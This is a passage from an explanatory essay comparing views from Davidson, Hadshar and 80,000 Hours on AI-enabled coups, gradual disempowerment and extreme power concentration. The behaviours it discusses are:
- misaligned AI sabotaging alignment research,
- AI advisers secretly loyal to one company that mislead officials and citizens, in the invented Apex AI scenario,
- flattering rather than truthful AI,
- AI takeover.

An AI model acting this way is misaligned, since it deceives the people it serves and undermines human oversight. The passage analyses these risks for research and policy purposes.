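If AI is badly misaligned, the main danger is an AI takeover. If AI is very well aligned, Davidson thinks gradual change won't disempower everyone. Gradual disempowerment is therefore most distinct from other risks when AI stays somewhat misaligned for years without trying to seize power, and he doubts that such a situation is stable.

During those years, Davidson expects developers to have millions of superintelligent AI systems working on alignment, each thinking more than a hundred times as fast as a person. If the systems are aligned well enough to make some progress, they can help build better-aligned successors, which do better research in turn. If they make little progress, they may be sabotaging the work, which again points to a takeover. Or they may be motivated only by reward in training, in which case they wouldn't hide their lack of effort, and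 people would probably notice.

"Gradual Disempowerment" also argues that people might not use a solution even if they find one. Safe AI might perform much worse than unsafe AI, and a company that adopted it would then lose to rivals that didn't. Duvenaud makes a similar point about agreements between competitors. People may be fine if coordination is easy, but if it is difficult, they could be disempowered even though they fully understand the danger.

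Davidson is closer to the gradual disempowerment argument than his ranking suggests. In his notes, he allows for a world in which people solve the technical problem but choose not to make AI truthful or align it to human interests. *Position* and the longer paper describe the economy, culture and the state as making one another worse. In the comments, Davidson asked why they wouldn't equally well keep one another healthy, given that they start out that way. He concluded that the argument is really about "competitive pressure to hand off to misaligned AI". He accepts that argument, but doubts that this usually ends with every human powerless if the AI never seeks power.

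### Davidson's best case for the other side

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson also tries to construct the most convincing version of gradual disempowerment he can. He imagines about 20 leading AI companies, several rival blocs of countries and hundreds of firms adapting AI for particular customers. AI systems that sometimes pursue their own preferences turn out to be very profitable to use. People who use them adopt beliefs that justify using them, such as that AI deserves a share of the world's resources or that what happens in 20 years doesn't matter. Customers dislike AI that contradicts these beliefs, so companies stop selling it.

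Those who see the problem are a shrinking minority, partly because they are reluctant to start AI companies. To keep up, they too have to use systems that give them less than 1% of the value and divert the rest to other ends. Governments can't agree to stop, because one country's AI can't trust a promise made by another's without inspecting that system's code and training data, and the other country won't allow the inspection for fear of spying. Leaders also have weaker selfish reasons to prevent this outcome than they would if their lives were at stake, because it can happen without anyone dying.

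He judged this coherent but unlikely on such a scale. Radical cultural change often happens because an older generation dies, and he expects people to live much longer. One reply was that old people mostly lose their influence well before they die, once they stop working and lose touch, which is what the paper predicts will happen to nearly everyone.

He then considered the harder case, in which developers know how to align AI, and found it more convincing than he had expected. In this scenario, companies could make truthful AI but don't, because flattering AI sells better, and they avoid admitting this even to themselves. With no truthful AI in use, nothing warns them. He still didn't think the danger was large, because AI has to be truthful wherever people can check its answers, and that honesty might carry over to other subjects. Companies could also keep truthful models for their own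 use. But that would help the companies more than the public, and a world where only insiders get honest advice looks a lot like gradual power concentration.

### Can the slow danger wait?

Davidson's argument about urgency bears most directly on what people should work on now. He argues that by the time a coup or an AI takeover is obvious, it may be too late to stop, and whoever is behind it will fight back. A slow loss of influence gives people time to see what is going wrong, and much better AI to help them fix it. If every human is losing power, everyone has a strong reason to act. He concludes that most of the work on gradual disempowerment can wait.

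One of the paper's authors answered that the process has already begun, with companies and countries racing to build AI instead of cooperating. People may also knowingly accept a bad bargain. A leader might choose to be rich and powerful for a hundred years and then let an AI take over. Each leader who accepts such a deal gains an advantage now, which pressures the rest to do the same. Even leaders who want to cooperate may be unable to agree on how to divide the gains. Davidson thought this story assumed misalignment without saying so, since a leader could hand over to an AI that represented their interests. He also said he was a bit confused about why humans would never manage to bring the process under control if the AI wasn't seeking power. Hadshar, his colleague, disagrees with him about waiting, partly because the point of no return could come early.

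Davidson's argument also works best if everyone loses power, since everyone would then want a remedy, but he considers that outcome the least likely. He finds gradual disempowerment much more convincing when a few people keep their power. Those people would have strong reasons to block a remedy, as coup plotters would. The slower pace still helps, but only if others act before those few are too strong to overrule.

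People who could stop a power grab might not recognise it in time. Duvenaud conceded that "Gradual Disempowerment" should perhaps have covered human power grabs, but argued that the slower the change, the harder it is to tell a selfish grab for power from an effort to grow so that rivals don't win. He asked whether starting a company or a political party is a power grab. In Forethought's story, Reeves does not seem to be planning a coup when he starts replacing his researchers with AI, so his colleagues would have little reason to stop him.

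## Why do Rose Hadshar and 80,000 Hours give slower routes more weight?

Hadshar helped write the main report on AI-enabled coups, and she still takes coups seriously. But in her work for 80,000 Hours, she gives much more space to wealth and to people's ability to understand what is happening around them. She thinks power could become extremely concentrated without anything that looks like a coup. She also suspects that by the time someone attempts one, the best chances to prevent it may have passed.

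### What the rankings measure

In June 2025, 80,000 Hours' *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* put AI-enabled power grabs near the top of the list and gradual disempowerment among the "emerging priorities", which 80,000 Hours considered more speculative. It wasn't sure how likely or severe power grabs were, but so few people were working on them that it thought they might be an even better use of an extra person's time than AI takeover. Its profile for the new entry, *AI-enabled power grabs*, drew largely on Forethought's coup report.

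Hadshar's profile *Extreme power concentration* replaced a much narrower one in October 2025, according to the 80,000 Hours archive. In a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, she said that she had first drafted a profile of AI-enabled coups. She changed it partly because she noticed that she cared more about other dynamics, but tone was also a significant part of the decision. Coups seemed a "spicy" subject that could divide people politically, and she wanted a title they were less likely to fight about. The new title is therefore weaker evidence of a changed forecast than it might seem.

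By July 2026, 80,000 Hours ranked extreme power concentration second among the core problems on its website, behind AI systems that seek power for themselves. Gradual disempowerment was still an emerging priority. The power concentration entry now covers a good deal of gradual change as well as coups, so its higher rank doesn't show that 80,000 Hours thinks coups matter more. It includes the intelligence curse, and companies that become rich enough to bypass governments without attacking them. The gradual disempowerment entry mainly adds the outcome in which AI systems end up with the power. Hadshar separated the two problems for convenience. Researchers on gradual disempowerment told her the line was arbitrary, and she more or less agreed.

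80,000 Hours ranks problems by their scale, how neglected they are and how easy they are to solve, so the ranks don't measure danger alone. It is also "pretty sure" that its order is wrong in some ways. In its profile of the slow danger, *Gradual Disempowerment*, it says it is unclear what the best interventions are and mostly recommends more research. A problem without clear solutions can rank lower even if it would be just as bad as one ranked above it. The ranking also draws on research and advice from Forethought, so the two organisations are not independent here either.

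### How the three dynamics feed one another

Hadshar's profile for 80,000 Hours describes three dynamics: power grabs, economic forces and epistemic interference. Any of them might be enough to concentrate power, but she worries most about combinations. Whoever captures a leading company or government can more easily get rich and control what people hear. Wealth buys political influence, which makes a later power grab easier. People who can't tell what is going on will struggle to stop a power grab or the concentration of wealth.

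The profile illustrates this with an invented company, Apex AI, which automates AI research in 2029. The US government fears falling behind China, so it merges American AI development under a council of officials and executives. Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's AI advisers. By 2032, AI companies generate most federal tax revenue. When the president proposes blocking a merger that would give Apex control of 60% of the computing power behind American AI, the council's economic models predict collapse and a Chinese victory, and the proposal is quietly dropped. Citizens who ask their own AI advisers about the merger hear that it serves the national interest. By 2035, the executives could seize the council, but they already get what they want.

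This story unfolds more slowly than the coup scenarios but has a lot in common with them. The council's AI systems secretly favour Apex, and outsiders can't detect this because their models are less advanced. The coup report describes the same secret loyalty and exclusive access, but here the AI does its damage by giving advice instead of commanding robots. Like the story of Reeves, this one depends on nobody else having equally advanced AI.

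Some of Hadshar's economic routes need no hidden loyalties. In the most ambitious, one company or country would "outgrow the world" by growing faster than everyone else until it has more than 99% of all resources. This looks very difficult. According to the profile's notes, the leader would have to start with over half of world output, give up the benefits of trade and stop its technology from spreading. It would also have to accept that a faction inside it might later use the same strategy.

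Hadshar introduced the profile in a forum post, *New 80k problem profile*. One reader replied that she had missed the most important economic argument. Large human organisations waste a lot of effort on coordination, and AI might not, so the biggest organisations could keep getting more efficient as they grew. Hadshar wasn't sure, because an economy that ran on copies of one system might be less inventive, and the copies might all fail in the same way. Even if the argument holds, she doesn't think it would let one country dominate unless its AI was also much better than everyone else's.

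Epistemic interference is the least studied of the three. Some of it could happen by accident, if technology changes too fast for people to follow or if AI advisers favour the companies that built them because nobody thought carefully about their training. Some would be deliberate; for example, a company could use AI to lobby every member of Congress with personalised arguments and help with their re-election campaigns.

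Hadshar's interviewer at 80,000 Hours was sceptical, noting that people have always worried about misinformation and that one study found most still get their news from trusted mainstream sources. Hadshar accepted that AI might improve matters overall, because it also makes checking facts easier. But she worries that the powerful would improve faster, because they have more data and better models and could pay for millions of AI copies to investigate a question at once. She expects journalists and judges to need AI just to keep up, and she considers groups like these more important checks on power than the public as a whole.

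Hadshar also conceded that extremely biased AI might do little harm because people would stop using it. The harder case is AI that is slightly biased but still very useful. This seems plausible, but there isn't much evidence for it yet. In her forum post, she wrote that she had found "surprisingly little analysis" of how epistemic interference would happen or how to stop it.

### Would governments still need their citizens?

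Hadshar compared her example, an America whose elections no longer decide much, to Russia, where people vote but the government is still not democratic. The intelligence curse makes it possible for a country to reach that point without a coup, and the main evidence for this curse comes from an older idea, the resource curse.

States that get most of their revenue from oil or diamonds often treat their people badly because they don't depend on their work. Hadshar's examples are the Gulf states, where citizens have little representation and migrant workers have few rights, and Equatorial Guinea, where the ruling family treats the state as its personal property. Norway also has a lot of oil but is still a democracy.

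One explanation is that Norway already had strong democratic institutions when the oil money arrived. That would be good news for today's democracies. The other is that Norway depends on oil less. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that she thought oil provided about 30% of government revenue in Norway, 70% in the Gulf states and 90% in Equatorial Guinea. These figures are rough, because she was speaking from memory and the shares change with the oil price. She expects all revenue to come from AI eventually, in one way or another, which would make every country more dependent on AI than Equatorial Guinea is on oil.

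We can't tell from these cases which explanation is right, because Norway had both advantages. A better test would be a country with strong democratic institutions that later came to rely on one resource for nearly all its revenue, but none of Hadshar's examples fits. She claims only that nobody should be confident the institutions would hold. She adds that earlier changes of this size had large political effects. Farming, for example, let families accumulate wealth and pass it on, and societies became much more hierarchical.

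Hadshar's interviewer objected that retired and unemployed people already vote, and that voters would be outraged if anyone tried to take the vote away. Hadshar doesn't expect anyone to try in a country like the United States. She is more worried that voters will campaign about other things, such as larger state payments or rights for AI systems, and overlook the checks and balances they will need once they live on those payments. Wealthy people who might have objected could be making so much money from their investments that they let it happen.

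She does expect governments to redistribute some of the wealth, although she doubts that rich countries will share much with poor ones. But payments from the state wouldn't give people back the leverage they had as workers.

Employment figures can test only the first step of this argument, that AI makes most people's labour less valuable. A sharp rise in unemployment would not show whether governments had begun to neglect the unemployed. Manual work is hard to automate, so Hadshar thinks some workers' labour may become more valuable before it becomes less so. She sees this as a possible opportunity for people to use their extra leverage to strengthen institutions before they lose it.

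### What Hadshar and Davidson disagree about

Hadshar and Davidson agree more than their different emphases suggest. Davidson also thinks that economics and epistemics matter, and both were part of his initial ideas about power grabs. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that she just thinks they are "more important on the margin than Tom expects", so in practice they disagree about where the next researcher or grant should go.

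Hadshar's main reason is timing. She imagines that power grabs might often come at the end of a long, messy process, in a world that already looks very different. A plan to protect today's US government from a coup would be of little use if the group that finally seized power was a new organisation of humans and AI systems. She also thinks it makes sense to work first on whatever will happen first, because people will have much more help from AI with whatever comes later.

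Davidson relies on the same point about future help from AI, but he uses it to argue that work on the slow danger can wait. The two conclusions are compatible if different parts of the slow danger arrive at different times. Mass unemployment may come late, but people could start to rely on biased AI advisers quite early. In *New 80k problem profile*, Hadshar suggests that epistemic interference might have an "early-ish point of no return", because people who can no longer make sense of events will probably lose every other contest too. If she is right, better AI would come too late to help, or people would have no way of knowing whether to trust it. She doesn't estimate how likely this is.

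The weighting also depends on how fast AI progresses. A company could secretly build a robot army only with a very large intelligence explosion, but a president could make the army's AI personally loyal without one, so coups remain possible if progress is slower. But Hadshar thinks epistemic interference matters more when progress is slower, because people need time to turn control of information into power. Someone who expects an extremely fast intelligence explosion therefore has more reason to agree with Davidson.

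Hadshar also gives several reasons to put less weight on the slower routes. Economic changes could take a long time and pass through very different stages, which makes them harder to predict and to influence now. She still wants some people to think about how a society could work without human labour.

Another reason depends on why concentrated power is bad. Hadshar objects to it mostly out of common sense and a dislike of a universe with one dominant actor. Some people argue instead that the worst outcome is a single ruler, who might have strange values and never question them, so that most of what could have been good about the future is lost. On that view, power grabs matter most, since it is difficult to end up with one person in charge without them. Hadshar calls this argument "galaxy-brained" and points out that even if it is right, the best time to prevent a power grab may be early,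 while it still looks like a gradual erosion of checks and balances.

Hadshar also believes that the slower routes involve people who deliberately seek power. When her interviewer suggested that such people were more worrying than structural forces, she agreed, if she had to pick, and said we will probably get a world full of them. A company that trains its AI to mislead the public is acting deliberately even if it never attempts a coup. Her view on this is closer to Davidson's than to that of Kulveit and colleagues, whose argument doesn't require anyone to want power.

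### What to work on

If Hadshar had to choose one area, she would choose epistemics, because it helps against coups, economic dominance and gradual disempowerment alike. One measure she likes is transparency about who is using which AI capabilities and how much computing power they are using. This could expose an executive who was keeping the best models for himself, and show a legislature that the government was coming to depend on one company. Other measures are narrower, and several could make one group safer by making another more dangerous.

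| Measure | What it could help prevent | How it could backfire |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency about AI capabilities and their use | Most routes, fast or slow | Could leak sensitive information |
| Audits for secret loyalties | Mainly coups | Could weaken companies as a check on governments |
| Government oversight of AI companies | Power grabs by company leaders | Could help officials seize power themselves |
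| AI tools that help people coordinate | Most routes, fast or slow | Could help plotters coordinate |

Auditors who removed every hidden loyalty from a company's AI systems might also remove a safeguard against a government power grab. A well-intentioned company might have secretly built in a way to switch off its systems if the government tried to use them to seize power. This isn't a strong argument against audits, since the public would have to trust a company's secret plans, but it shows why Hadshar worries about moving the danger from one group to another.

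One reader of Hadshar's forum post thought it left out the best idea, which was to ban superintelligent AI until developers know how to make it safe. Hadshar replied that less capable AI might already be enough to concentrate power dangerously. A ban would then have to cover that too, and might have to begin quite soon.

Very few people work on any of this. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that the problem could be a hundredth as important as preventing extinction from AI and still be competitive, because it is so much more neglected. That looks too generous, because the difference in neglectedness is perhaps thirtyfold. 80,000 Hours estimates in *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* that around 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control, compared with the few dozen in Hadshar's profile. The gap would be wider if she counted only people who work on power concentration full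 time.

Funding has become easier to find since Hadshar wrote the profile. In September 2025, she knew of only one public round of grants, a $4 million programme. This was apparently the Future of Life Institute's *How to mitigate AI-driven power concentration*, which offered up to that amount and funded 13 projects, including investigative journalism and an index of how AI helps governments become more authoritarian. Longview Philanthropy followed in 2026 with a larger effort, its *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration*, which closed on 2 July. Longview expected typical grants of between $100,000 and $2 million a year, so two of the largest could match the earlier programme's total within a year. The request's twelve priority areas include secret loyalties and autonomous weapons, but also what happens when a government's revenue no longer depends on its citizens.

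Despite the high ranking, 80,000 Hours advises most people to keep the risk in mind rather than work on it directly. There are few jobs, and nobody has found a solution that many people could usefully work on. Clumsy work could also do harm, since detailed accounts of how to seize power might give somebody ideas, and people who think their rivals are about to seize power might try to do so first. People who already work at AI companies or in government can still help by noticing when an ordinary decision would give one group more power. 80,000 Hours thinks working on the problem directly is probably the best option for the few who are well placed to do it, as long as they have good judgement about what could backfire and people around them who will tell them when they are wrong.
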